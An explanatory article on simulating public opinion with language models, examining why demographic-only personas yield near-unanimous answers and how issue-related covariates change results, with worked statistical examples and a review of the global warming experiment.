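# Simulating public opinion with language models: demographics alone versus demographics with covariates

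## Simulated survey respondents and the meaning of "uniform" opinion

Silicon sampling means having a language model answer survey questions in the role of many people described to it, then treating the answers as a sample of public opinion. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Given a description of a person and a question, it can produce an answer that such a person might give. Much of the method's appeal is its low price. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) generated 5,441 simulated answers in an hour for about 70 cents. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, does not simulate opinion with AI, according to remarks by its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

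When a language model simulates survey respondents from demographic facts alone, such as age, sex, race, education and income, their answers can be almost unanimous. In a well-known experiment, nearly every simulated American believed in global warming, compared with about 73% of real adults. Adding facts about each person's relation to the issue produced disagreement, though disagreement alone does not make a simulation realistic. The evidence is harder to interpret because researchers use "uniform" for two opposite patterns and often use "demographic" for facts that are really political opinions.

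### From a real respondent to a simulated one

A researcher usually starts from a survey that real people have already answered, such as the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. The researcher writes one respondent's recorded traits as a short description, called a persona, and puts it in a prompt, followed by a survey question and its answer options. The model returns one answer. After repeating this for every respondent, the researcher adds up the simulated answers and compares the totals with the survey's.

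An invented prompt with demographics only might read:

> You are a 46-year-old white woman. You finished high school and your household earns $52,000 a year. How worried are you about global warming: very, somewhat, not very, or not at all? Give one answer.

The same prompt with covariates:

> You are a 46-year-old white woman. You finished high school and your household earns $52,000 a year. You have thought a little about global warming, you seldom discuss it with friends or family, and the issue is not very important to you. How worried are you about global warming: very, somewhat, not very, or not at all? Give one answer.

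In statistics, a covariate is any variable recorded alongside the one under study. In research on simulating public opinion, it means only a psychological or issue-related fact added to the demographics. The second prompt adds facts that are relevant to how worried the woman is, but it doesn't include her level of worry.

Each step requires decisions. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review of the field, count the question wording, the order of the options, the rules for reading the model's reply and the treatment of refusals as parts of the simulation, so changing any of them may change the simulated public. Researchers also build personas in different ways. Sun and colleagues drew each trait separately at random from its totals among ANES respondents, without using real individuals, so a simulated Democrat was as likely to be a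 conservative as a simulated Republican was. Other researchers skip the personas' answers and ask the model directly what share of a group would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call this estimation, and call answering as one person at a time emulation.

### Where the idea came from

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They turned the records of American National Election Studies (ANES) respondents from 2012, 2016 and 2020 into first-person backstories, then measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each presidential candidate's name after "I voted for". The simulated Republican share was within about six percentage points of the real one in all three elections.

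Those backstories included party identification, ideology and interest in politics as well as race, gender and age, so the founding success did not test demographics alone. Party identification seems to account for much of that success. GPT-3's predicted vote matched the respondent's own about 97% of the time for strong partisans. The one conspicuous failure was among independents who leaned to neither party, for whom it matched 53% of the time in 2020, barely better than chance.

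Argyle and colleagues were looking for what they called "algorithmic fidelity," the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those in real groups of people. Matching the totals is not enough. If churchgoing and voting go together among real Americans, they should go together about as strongly among simulated ones.

A model that simulates people faithfully on one subject may not do so on another. In *Framework-based qualitative analysis of free responses of Large Language Models*, Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have to check fidelity for each research question. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to simulate interviews about exercise with heart-failure patients, matching each simulated patient to a real one. The main themes resembled those of the real interviews, but the tone and structure did not,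 and one simulated patient recited the World Health Organization's exercise guidelines word for word. Amirova and colleagues concluded that the model's fidelity was too low for their purpose.

### Two opposite patterns with one name

In ordinary English, uniform opinion is opinion that hardly varies. In statistics, a uniform distribution spreads answers equally over the options, which is about as much disagreement as a question allows. The clearer names are near-unanimity for the ordinary sense and flat distribution for the statistical one. With invented figures for the question about worry:

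| Answer | Real survey | Near-unanimity | Flat distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 35% | 97% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 30% | 2% | 25% |
| Not very worried | 20% | 1% | 25% |
| Not at all worried | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Total variation distance is the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for two distributions to match. To match the survey, 62% of the near-unanimous public would have to change their answers, compared with only 15% of the flat public, even though the near-unanimous public is concentrated on the survey's most common answer and the flat one carries no information. Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale the answers have to move. By that measure, the near-unanimous public is off by an average of 1.11 steps per person and the flat one by 0.35.

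A low distance is evidence that a model reflects public opinion only if it is lower than the distance for a flat distribution. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore use a flat distribution, which they call "uniform", as a baseline. On their 59 Pew questions about the economy, this baseline was on average 27% away from real people's answers.

Both patterns appear in real simulations. When Sun and colleagues asked simulated respondents whether a family is better or worse off if the man works and the woman stays at home, 96% said it makes no difference. Their personas included party and ideology, so leaving politics out cannot be the only cause of near-unanimity. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports the same tendency across 27 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The standard deviation of the simulated answers, a measure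 of how widely they spread around their average, was only about 24% of that of the human answers. On some questions about serious moral wrongs, all the simulated respondents chose the same option.

An even spread of answers tends to have a more mundane cause, such as a bias toward an option's label or position. Hou and Wang describe tests in which Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options, and many models' answers moved closer to an even spread. A program that always picked option A, regardless of its content, would produce an even spread under the same shuffling.

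### Variation between groups and within them

The marginal distribution of a question is the share of the whole population choosing each answer. A conditional distribution is the share choosing each answer among people who fit one description, such as women under 30. Hou and Wang examine simulated data using a rule that connects the two: the total variation in answers equals the average variation within groups plus the variation between the groups' averages.

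For most demographic groupings, opinions vary far more within groups than between them. *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (Nadeem, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,511 American adults in which 49% of men and 38% of women identified with the Republican Party or leaned toward it. Campaigns care about an 11-point gap, but if the population is half men and half women, sex accounts for only about 1% of the variation in Republican affiliation. Statisticians call this fraction the variance explained, or R², which is the share of the variation in answers that a set of facts about respondents can predict. Even among Black adults, the most one-sided racial group, 14% identified as Republican or leaned Republican, and another 13% leaned toward neither party or declined to say.

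A simulation can lose the variation within groups and still produce a total close to the real one, so checking only the total can miss the problem. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, 99.96% of simulated Democrats voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and 99.22% of simulated Republicans voted for Donald Trump, both higher shares than among real partisans. Yet Biden's average share across the whole simulated electorate was 57.4%, close to the 58.9% among real respondents.

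### Party and ideology are attitudes

Party identification is the party, if any, that a person says they feel they belong to. *Party Identification*, a teaching page from the social science data archive ICPSR, calls it "an important attitude that influences the vote" and describes the usual seven-point scale, from strong Democrat through independent to strong Republican. Ideology, where people place themselves between liberal and conservative, is also a self-reported political outlook.

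Pollsters have argued for years about whether party identification is a demographic or an attitude because the answer affects weighting, the adjustment that makes a sample match known facts about the population. Pew Research Center wrote in *Party Affiliation and Election Polls in 2012* (2012) that party identification "is an attitude, not a demographic". Pew had interviewed the same voters twice, less than a month apart, around the 2008 election, and 15% gave a different answer the second time. Pew has since begun to weight on party, using a different method from the one it rejected then, but the question still measures the same thing. *Just Weight! The Case for Dynamic Party Identification Weighting* (2006) argues for weighting on party and still classes party identification as a political attitude.

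Most voters in Pew's test did give the same answer twice, and Gallup describes party as a changeable attitude for at least some Americans, not necessarily all. But party affiliation can change while a person's decade of birth stays fixed. According to Nadeem, 37% of Americans born in the 1980s were on the Republican side in 2021, 49% in 2022 and 40% in 2026, though some of that variation is sampling error.

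Even a perfectly stable party label would be a problem for simulation, because it reveals part of the answer. A model given the label "strong Republican" before a question about gun control already has one political opinion from which to predict another. Hou and Wang therefore say that using party identification changes the task if the intended application starts from demographics alone. It also requires data that only another opinion survey can provide, since government statistics include the number of women over 65 in Ohio but not the number of strong Republicans.

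Many studies nonetheless count party and ideology as demographics. Sun and colleagues list eight "demographic" variables, including party, ideology and political interest. Grief-Albert and colleagues test six "demographic" groups, four of which are Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal and the very conservative. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) include party and political views in their personas for the General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of American attitudes, but not in those for the World Values Survey. Their models do worse on the World Values Survey, and the less detailed personas may be part of the reason.

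Differing definitions of "demographics only" also confuse comparisons between studies. If a "demographics only" persona includes party affiliation, it already contains much of what a covariate would add on a political question, so adding covariates will look less useful than it is. Only personas that omit party and ideology can show how well demographics work alone.

### Three levels of accuracy

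A simulation can be right about population shares, differences between groups, or individual answers, but accuracy at one level is little evidence of accuracy at the others. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) treats accuracy for individuals and for populations as "not interchangeable". In 2023, Argyle and colleagues said they did not expect GPT-3's answers to match each respondent's.

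Hou and Wang give an example in which a simulation gets the population total right but the groups wrong. Two groups of equal size answer yes 30% and 70% of the time, so the population answers yes 50% of the time. A simulation that gives 50% for both groups matches the population total but erases the 40-point difference between them. Errors can also cancel. In another of their examples, the real groups are unchanged, but the simulation draws too many people from the first group (70% of the total) and overstates the share of yes answers in each group (40% and 80%). Its total is 52%, close to the true 50%. Correcting the mix of personas raises the total to 60%.

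Group differences can also be too large in simulated answers. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. This is over-determination, where a persona's traits predict the simulated answers much better than the same traits predict real people's answers.

The usual measure for individual answers is accuracy, the fraction of people whose own answer the model reproduces. Interpreting it requires a floor and a ceiling. Chen and colleagues use a lookup table as their floor, which returns the most common answer among real people with similar recorded traits. The ceiling is below 100% because people do not always give the same answer when asked again. Hou and Wang cite a study in which respondents who retook GSS questions repeated their earlier answers 79.5%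 of the time.

One model's results on the GSS show that a model can closely match the population's answers and still misrepresent differences between groups. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, for the probability that each described person would choose each answer. Its population shares were close to the real ones, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.017, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means completely different ones. Its accuracy for individuals was 58.9%, the same as the lookup table's. It still overestimated how much of the variation in answers group membership explains, typically by about ten percentage points.

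## Why weak predictors can yield a unanimous forecast

Demographics are a poor guide to what a person thinks, but that alone does not explain why a simulator gives nearly everyone the same answer. Poor information leads to near-unanimity only if the simulator also turns that information into answers in a particular way.

### Four groups and two simulators

An invented population has four demographic groups of equal size, in which 60%, 70%, 78% and 84% of people believe some claim, so 73% of the whole population believes it. A hypothetical simulator has all four shares exactly right and has no other information.

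A sampler answers for each person at random, using the percentages for their group, so a member of the 60% group has a 60% chance of "yes". Apart from random error, it returns 73% overall and reproduces the differences between the groups. Another simulator might give each person the most common answer in their group. Believers are the majority in all four groups, so this likeliest-answer rule returns 100%. Both simulators have the same correct information.

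The groups explain very little of the variance in the answers. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, that variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes", so here it is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197. The groups' shares lie 13, 3, 5 and 11 points from the average, which makes the variance between groups 0.0081. The R² is therefore about 4%. If the sampler were given only the overall figure of 73%, without the groups, its total would still be 73%.

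Predicting each group's most likely answer produces a unanimous forecast here because the majority is on the same side in every group. If the shares agreeing with the claim were instead 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%, the groups would explain about 5% of the variance, hardly more than before. The same rule would then forecast 50% agreement overall, which matches the real total, but it would have everyone in two groups agree with the claim and everyone in the other two disagree.

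### Why a good forecaster repeats the same answer

For anyone who wants to get as many individual answers right as possible, the likeliest-answer rule is the best strategy available. Suppose that a share p of a group believes the claim and a forecaster says "believes" with probability q. The expected share of correct forecasts is

> qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

Expected accuracy rises with q whenever p is above one half, so the best q is 1, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. In the invented population, the likeliest-answer rule is right for 73% of individuals and the sampler for only 62%. A researcher choosing between them on individual accuracy would pick the likeliest-answer rule, which leaves no dissenters in the forecast.

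Hou and Wang consider a different score. The simulator reports a probability for each option, and its penalty is the squared gap between those probabilities and the answer the person gave. Hou and Wang show that the expected penalty is lowest when the reported probabilities equal the real share of people who chose each option.

As a baseline, Chen and colleagues used a lookup table that predicts the likeliest answer for each cell, without a language model. None of their four models beat it at predicting individuals' answers, either on American attitudes or on values across 63 countries. But treating its predictions as a sample of the public would leave out the minority answers in every cell.

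Sometimes researchers ask for this kind of forecast. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked their models for each described person's "most likely response" and compared the totals with real surveys. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would make the simulated population unanimous. Without personas, their six models came closer to the surveys on questions where people largely agree than on questions that divide them. Always choosing the most likely answer would produce the same pattern, because it leaves out few people when most agree.

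### Adding a covariate

Now suppose each persona also includes whether the person cares about the issue. In the invented population, 63.3% care, and 95% of them believe the claim. Of the 36.7% who do not care, 35% believe it, so the total who believe it is still 73%. These figures are consistent with the four demographic groups if the 95% and 35% rates hold inside each group and the groups differ only in the share of members who care (about 42%, 58%, 72% and 82%). Caring explains about 42% of the variance in belief, ten times as much as demographics do.

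The most-likely-answer rule now makes everyone who cares a believer and everyone else a doubter, so it returns 63%. The forecast is no longer unanimous and is closer to the truth than 100% was, but it is still ten points too low. The rule still gives everyone with the same description the same answer, so it counts the doubters among those who care (3.2% of the population) as believers and the believers among those who do not care (12.8% of the population) as doubters.

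With other numbers, the fault would not show in the total. If 73% of people cared, and 90% of them believed the claim against 27% of the rest, the real total would again be 73%. Predicting each person's most likely answer would also give 73%, but the prediction would be wrong for 10% of those who care and 27% of those who do not.

### Answering with the average

Many survey questions ask for a number, such as worry on a scale from 0 to 10. A forecaster who wants to keep the squared error low should then answer with the group's average. The cost follows from the rule connecting variation within groups and between them, called the law of total variance. With Y for the answer and X for the persona, it reads:

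> Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

E is the average over the population, and the vertical bar means "among people with this persona". Hou and Wang derive the law by splitting each person's distance from the overall average into their distance from their group's average and the distance from that group's average to the overall average. They then square the sum and average over everyone, which gives the two terms on the right. The cross-product vanishes because distances from a group's average cancel within that group. For the four demographic groups, the law gives 0.1971 = 0.1890 + 0.0081.

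R² is the last term divided by the total. A simulator that always answers with the group's average removes all variation within groups and keeps the variation between them, so the variance of its answers is R² times the human variance. Their standard deviation is the human standard deviation multiplied by the square root of R². If the persona explains 4% of the variance, the simulated answers spread a fifth as widely as real ones, and if it explains 42%, about two-thirds as widely.

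If a simulator answers a numeric question with each group's average, the population average stays exactly right, because it is the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. The simulated public can therefore have the correct mean but almost none of the real disagreement. On a yes-or-no question, giving each group's most likely answer can make the total wrong as well. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, the simulated standard deviation is 24% of the human one. Answering with the average would produce that ratio if the personas explained about 6% of the human variance, though other faults could produce it too.

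Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, apply the same distinction to language models. A model might answer like a respondent drawn at random from the people who match the persona, or like a judge who works out what such a person would typically say. The two models they tested behaved more like the judge, and both showed strong over-determination.

### Sharpening

Some rules fall between drawing at random and always giving the most likely answer, because they exaggerate the differences between probabilities. Sharpening raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, raising 0.7 and 0.3 to the fourth power gives 0.2401 and 0.0081, which rescale to about 0.97 and 0.03. Language models have a setting, called temperature, that can do this to the probabilities of the next word or word fragment. A temperature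 of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.25 has the same effect as raising them to the fourth power, and values near 0 leave only the most likely option.

The table shows the share of simulated people who believe the claim in the invented population.

| How the simulator answers | Demographics only | With the covariate |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the real shares | 73% | 73% |
| Squares the shares, rescales, then draws | 86% | 71% |
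| Raises them to the fourth power, rescales, then draws | 95% | 66% |
| Always gives the likeliest answer | 100% | 63% |

The sampler returns 73% with or without the covariate, so weak information alone does not cause unanimity. The covariate reduces the error from a rule that exaggerates majorities, because a group already 95% in favour has few dissenters for the rule to remove. The third row also shows that a simulated public can be nearly unanimous even when the simulator draws every answer at random, so a few dissenters do not prove that the sampling was faithful.

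### How little demographics predict

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how well facts about people predict their judgements. They took ten datasets in which several people had rated the same short texts, such as Reddit comments for offensiveness or emails for politeness, and used regression to separate differences between the texts from differences between the raters. Facts about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The figure was above 10% in only one dataset, which recorded attitudes and habits as well as demographics.

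Hu and Collier's regression adds up the separate effect of each fact about a respondent and ignores combinations, so a better method might predict more from the same facts. They call it a weak baseline. They also ran a regression on the 2012 American presidential vote, in which respondents' traits explained 72% of the variance. But those traits again included attitudes and behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how much demographics alone can explain.

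Opinion surveys give low figures too. Suchecki and Florès used 31 facts about each of 14,000 Europeans to predict their answers to 15 questions about topics such as trust, immigration and climate change. Together, the facts explained an average of 19% of the variance in answers to a question. Nine facts about social and living conditions, including age, gender, education and how well the household gets by on its income, accounted for about six of those 19 points. Country accounted for another six, and 21 statements of personal values for seven. Even political views can be weak predictors of other attitudes. In Chen and colleagues' American data, political views explained about 10% of the variation in opinions on the roles of men and women.

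Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, measured how much people with the same demographics agree. They used Pew surveys that recorded region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status and income. For pairs of people with the same demographics, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The scores clustered around 0.5. In one example, two Asian women who were both political independents disagreed about how important it is for gun owners with children at home to keep all their guns unloaded. One thought it was essential, and the other thought it was important but not essential.

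A kappa of 0.5 allows frequent disagreement, but it does not mean that demographics explain half of opinion. For two people from the same group in the invented population, kappa on the single question is 0.04, the same as R². The Pew scores are probably much higher because they are calculated across many questions for each pair. Some answers are popular with almost everyone, so nearly any two Americans would agree more often than chance predicts. Isolating the contribution of demographics would require comparing these pairs with pairs whose demographics differ.

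A model given only demographics cannot distinguish such people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women with identical profiles in an American nutrition survey, one of whom consumes 800 kcal and the other 2,200. A model could still produce a realistic sample by assigning low figures to some women with that profile and high figures to others in the right proportions.

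Suchecki and Florès list personal history, the circumstances of the moment and measurement error among the sources of the variation that demographics miss. A simulation meant to match a survey has to reproduce all of this variation, including the part that is not settled opinion and would change if the same people answered again a week later.

### Three candidate causes

If weak predictors are not enough to produce a near-unanimous forecast, there are three main possible causes in the model: it chooses the most likely answer, its probabilities for groups differ from the real shares, or it ignores part of the persona. Changing the procedure should affect the forecast differently in each case.

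| Candidate cause, acting alone | Ask the model for a group's shares | Put the same persona to it many times | Change one fact in the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest answer | Shares are about right | Nearly always the same answer | Answer changes only if the majority changes |
| Wrong beliefs about groups | Shares are wrong | Answers vary, in the wrong proportions | Proportions change by the wrong amount |
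| Ignoring part of the persona | Same shares for groups that really differ | Answers vary, in the proportions of a broader group | Nothing changes if the model ignores that fact |

If a model always picks the most likely answer for each persona, a simulated public can contain no more distinct sets of answers than distinct personas. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, reports a result that fits this. On all four scales, personas that included survey answers produced a larger proportion of distinct response patterns than personas with demographics alone. The result would also fit a model that draws answers at random but exaggerates the probability of the most likely ones. Fröhling and colleagues argue that a model's default answer tends towards the majority view, and that the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant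 strengthens this tendency.

Wrong estimates of group opinion can produce near-unanimity even when a model samples faithfully from its probabilities. If it puts the share of believers at 97% in every group, about 97% of its simulated respondents will be believers. Suchecki and Florès report a result that would be hard to explain by the likeliest-answer rule alone. In their sample of Europeans, 35% said they were "hardly" interested in politics and 33% said "quite". A model that had correct estimates and always gave the likeliest answer should have answered "hardly interested" for many of the profiles. Instead, "quite interested" made up 80% of the answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

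Simulating more people makes a wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it. Hou and Wang work through a case in which 45% of real people would say yes, but on average 50% of simulated respondents do so. A nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true figure 81% of the time with 100 simulated respondents, but only 11% of the time with 1,000.

An apparent error in a model's assumptions may also come from an unclear prompt. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents from 30 European Social Survey countries with two small open models. On some questions, the models ranked the countries in reverse order. The prompts gave the answer scale only as numbers. When Wang labeled the two ends of the scale in words, the reversal disappeared.

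Ignoring part of the persona also produces unanimity only when combined with the likeliest-answer rule. In the invented population, a sampler that ignored the demographics but had the overall share right would still return 73%. Under the likeliest-answer rule, if the model ignores whether the person cares, the forecast rises from 63% back to 100%, the same as without the covariate.

It is also hard to tell whether a model is ignoring weak predictors or choosing the likeliest answer. Hu and Collier gave models personas based on 600 American voters, with two versions of each persona, and tested them on 21 survey questions. The better the facts in the persona predicted real answers, the better the models' answers predicted them. But when the facts explained less than 10% of the variance, even the best models' answers often predicted nothing. Either ignoring weak predictors or choosing the likeliest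 answer could produce this result. In the invented population, a model that chooses the likeliest answer takes account of each group's share and still answers "yes" for everybody, and a constant answer cannot predict who says "no".

A change in a model's answers when a persona is added doesn't prove that the model used the information in the persona. On one set of offensive posts, Llama-2-70b's answers predicted 17% of the variance in human ratings without personas and 40% with them, although the raters' traits explained only about 3% of the variance in the ratings. The personas must have helped in some way other than by supplying information about the raters, perhaps by making the task clearer.

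A more direct check is to change one fact and leave the rest alone. Wang gave every simulated respondent the wrong country to test whether the country label affected the answers. Wang also compared personas with and without the country, and found that adding it to age, gender and year of birth raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding further details brought no consistent gain. The label clearly affected the answers. It is less clear whether the other details did too, because facts about individuals can do little to improve an estimate of a country's average. Comparing people within countries is a harder test of those facts, and there the simulated answers had almost no relation to the answers of the people described, whichever persona Wang used.

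## The global warming experiment with and without covariates

The best-known case of near-unanimity comes from research on climate opinion. In *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that two OpenAI models could reproduce how Americans vote for president, but not what they think about global warming unless the persona also described the person's relation to the issue. An earlier version, *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?*, came out in November 2023, so the experiment is now more than three years old.

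### Two surveys, two models and two kinds of persona

The real answers came from Climate Change in the American Mind, a national survey that Yale and George Mason University conduct jointly. Lee and colleagues used the data for 2017 and 2021. For each year they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the part of an interviewee, once with demographics alone and once with three covariates added:

- how important the person finds global warming
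- how often the person discusses it with family and friends
- whether the person is aware of the scientific consensus on it

That gave the researchers four simulated publics to compare with each year's survey. One of the prompts appears in George Mason University's *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (2024), the research team's summary for general readers. The prompt begins "You are a Black female aged between 30-44" and later asks "Do you believe that global warming is happening?"

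The survey's own question was more even-handed, at least in 2015. According to *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, which used that year's data, interviewers asked whether global warming "is or is not happening". A one-sided question might push some simulated answers toward "yes", and Lee and colleagues say that simulations need care with question format, among other things.

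### Nearly everyone believes

When given only demographics, the models estimated that nearly everyone in the United States believes global warming is happening, compared with about 73% of adults in the survey. Using GPT-4, the newer model, did not correct this overestimate. With only demographics, GPT-4 produced the highest share of believers in the university's charts for 2017, and GPT-3.5 produced the highest for 2021.

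A unanimous public would be 27% away from the survey in total variation distance, and a flat distribution over "yes", "no" and "don't know" would be about 40% away. On this question, a nearly unanimous simulation is therefore much closer to the survey than the flat baseline, even though it leaves out almost everyone who disagrees.

Adding the covariates brought the totals closer to the survey, and GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 with covariates overestimated disbelief, which it had underestimated without them. In both years, it had the highest share of "no" answers in the university's charts. "Don't know" was rare throughout, though slightly less so in the survey and in GPT-4's answers with covariates.

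Lee and colleagues found similar patterns for the causes of global warming and for worry about it. Covariates improved the estimates, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Simulations using demographics alone gave the largest share of "very worried" Americans in both years (GPT-3.5's for 2017 and GPT-4's for 2021), overstating how worried real Americans were.

The result on causes depends partly on the result on belief. In 2015 the survey's question about causes began "Assuming global warming is happening", but it included an option for people who thought it wasn't. A simulation with too few disbelievers will therefore tend to be inaccurate on causes too, and correcting their number will improve the results on both questions.

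With both demographics and covariates, GPT-4's accuracy in predicting beliefs and attitudes about global warming ranged from 53% to 91%. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the most common answer to each question. On a question with four options, where the most common answer might account for 35% of people, 53% would be a good result. On whether global warming is happening, any score below 73% would be worse than answering "yes" every time.

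### Why the vote came out right

Lee and colleagues got good results for presidential voting without the covariates, possibly because American presidential elections are close. If the models gave each group's most likely answer, their errors could cancel out in a close election, but on global warming, where a large majority agrees, nearly all the errors could be in the same direction.

Another possible reason is that the personas included party or ideology. George Mason University's summary lists the demographics as "age, gender, ethnicity, etc.", which leaves unclear whether either was included. If party was among them, the good result for voting is weak evidence of how well demographics work alone. Party seems to have accounted for much of the predictive accuracy in Argyle and colleagues' study of GPT-3, first circulated as *Out of One, Many* (2022).

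A newer model shows a similar dependence on politics. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) measures how far GPT-4.1-mini's answers to ten questions from the American National Election Studies followed the real differences between groups. The score is zero when the simulated answers have no relation to a trait and positive when they track the real differences. Ideology scored 0.085 and party 0.062, while no other trait scored above 0.008. A score near zero could mean either that the model gives the same answers whatever the trait, or that it varies its answers in ways that do not match real people.

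Personas that include party could still produce near-unanimity on an issue as partisan as global warming. In the invented electorate below, half the voters are Democrats and half are Republicans. The simulator has the real shares of opinion in both parties but always gives each persona's most likely answer.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Real total | Simulated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
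| Votes Republican | 5% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Believes global warming is happening | 95% | 51% | 73% | 100% |

The simulator uses the same facts and the same rule for both questions, yet it gets the vote exactly right and makes belief in global warming unanimous. If belief among Republicans were 49% instead of 51%, the simulated total would drop from 100% to 50%. We therefore can't tell from the contrast that Lee and colleagues found whether their personas included party, or whether the models understood voting better than climate opinion.

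The models may also have seen more information about how demographic groups vote. News reports regularly break down election results by race, sex, age and education, but probably do so less often for belief in global warming. To test this explanation, a researcher could ask the models what share of each group voted for each candidate and what share believes in global warming. If the answers were accurate for voting but not for global warming, the difference in results would come from what the models had learned about the groups.

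### Black Americans

Even GPT-4 with covariates, the best-performing combination, tended to underestimate the number of Black Americans who believe that global warming is happening. In the 2023 version of their article, Lee and colleagues described an underestimate of Black Americans' worry about global warming. In the 2024 version, they refer more broadly to Black Americans' opinions about it.

The covariates did not remove this bias, and they may have introduced it on the question of whether global warming is happening. A simulation in which nearly everyone believes that it is happening can't underestimate belief by much in any sizeable group. For example, if 98% of simulated respondents believed it and 10% were Black, then even if every doubter were Black, 80% of the Black respondents would still be believers.

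GPT-4 might have associated being Black with doubt or indifference about global warming. It might also have treated the covariates as meaning the same thing in every group when they do not. Suppose Black and white Americans believe in global warming at the same rate, but Black Americans discuss it less with family and friends. A simulator that treats less discussion as a sign of doubt would underestimate belief among Black Americans even if it ignored race. A researcher could check by changing only the race in each persona. If the answers stayed the same, the race label could not be the cause.

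The direction of the error also depends on the experiment. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) used personas without covariates in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* and found that, on average, six models overestimated Black Americans' concern about the climate.

### How much the covariates give away

The improvement with covariates is less impressive if the covariates nearly contain the answer. Someone who calls global warming extremely important has almost said that it is happening. The question about scientists is worded much like the question about belief. In 2015 it asked what percentage of climate scientists "think that human-caused global warming is happening". Answers to the two questions are likely to be correlated, although a person can know what scientists think and disagree with them.

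Discussing global warming with family and friends reveals less about a person's views, because a committed sceptic may also talk about it constantly. But it is still related to those views. As the title of *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* indicates, people who discuss the subject tend to become more accepting of the science.

An invented example shows how much a simulation could gain by restating a covariate. Suppose 70% of respondents think scientists agree that global warming is happening. Of these, 92% believe it is happening, compared with 29% of everyone else, so 73% of all respondents believe it. A one-line program containing no information about public opinion could answer "yes" for every persona that mentions scientific agreement and "no" for the rest. It would estimate that 70% believe global warming is happening and would be right about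 86% of individuals, which is within the range of accuracy that Lee and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

A realistic total and high accuracy are not enough to rule out that GPT-4 worked as in the example, though the example does not show that it did. Ruling this out would require GPT-4 to outperform a lookup table or a regression that used the same covariates. Another check is to remove the most informative facts and measure how much accuracy remains. Suchecki and Florès later ran a version of this check, deleting the top three facts from their European personas.

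Kim and colleagues left such covariates out of their own study because including them can make a simulation circular. They also point out that researchers usually don't have this information about the people they want to simulate. Researchers would have to survey people about global warming to learn how important each person considers it. The same survey could ask whether they believe it is happening, which would leave little need for a language model to estimate that belief.

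The objection has less force when the aim is to predict answers to new questions. The research team presents this use as an advantage of language models over conventional statistics, since a model can answer a question that has never appeared in a survey. A researcher with an old survey that included the three covariates could try out new questions on simulated versions of its respondents. The question of whether global warming is happening is a weak test of this use, because the covariates are so closely related to it. Opinions on a carbon tax or a local wind farm would be a better test, since people who agree about the science can disagree about what to do about it.

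### What could have caused the unanimity

The models may have chosen the most likely answer, misestimated group opinion, or ignored part of the persona, and the results do not show which.

Always choosing the most likely answer would explain both the unanimity and why GPT-4 answered "no" too often with covariates. The same rule also produced too many disbelievers in the invented population of four demographic groups once the persona included a covariate.

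But a model with wrong estimates could produce the same surplus. It might estimate that 97% of people in every demographic group believe in global warming, and that people who consider the issue unimportant nearly always deny it. Drawing answers at random from those estimates would give near-unanimity without covariates and too many disbelievers with them.

Alternatively, a model might give the country's most common answer to this question regardless of age, sex or race. Its answer could still change with the covariates because, unlike the demographics, they mention global warming.

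Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 can't separate these explanations, because OpenAI changed more than one thing between them. Lee and colleagues' eight simulated publics all concern one issue, on which most Americans are on the same side. A low temperature setting could also have contributed to the unanimity.

The question itself is also unusual because it has a correct answer. Global warming is happening, and a model trained to give correct answers may say so regardless of the persona. Questions about voting have no correct answer, which might help explain the contrast. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the demographics-only publics also had too many very worried people, and there is no correct amount of worry. Sun and colleagues also got near-unanimity on their question about men's and women's roles, which has no factual answer.

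### Newer models

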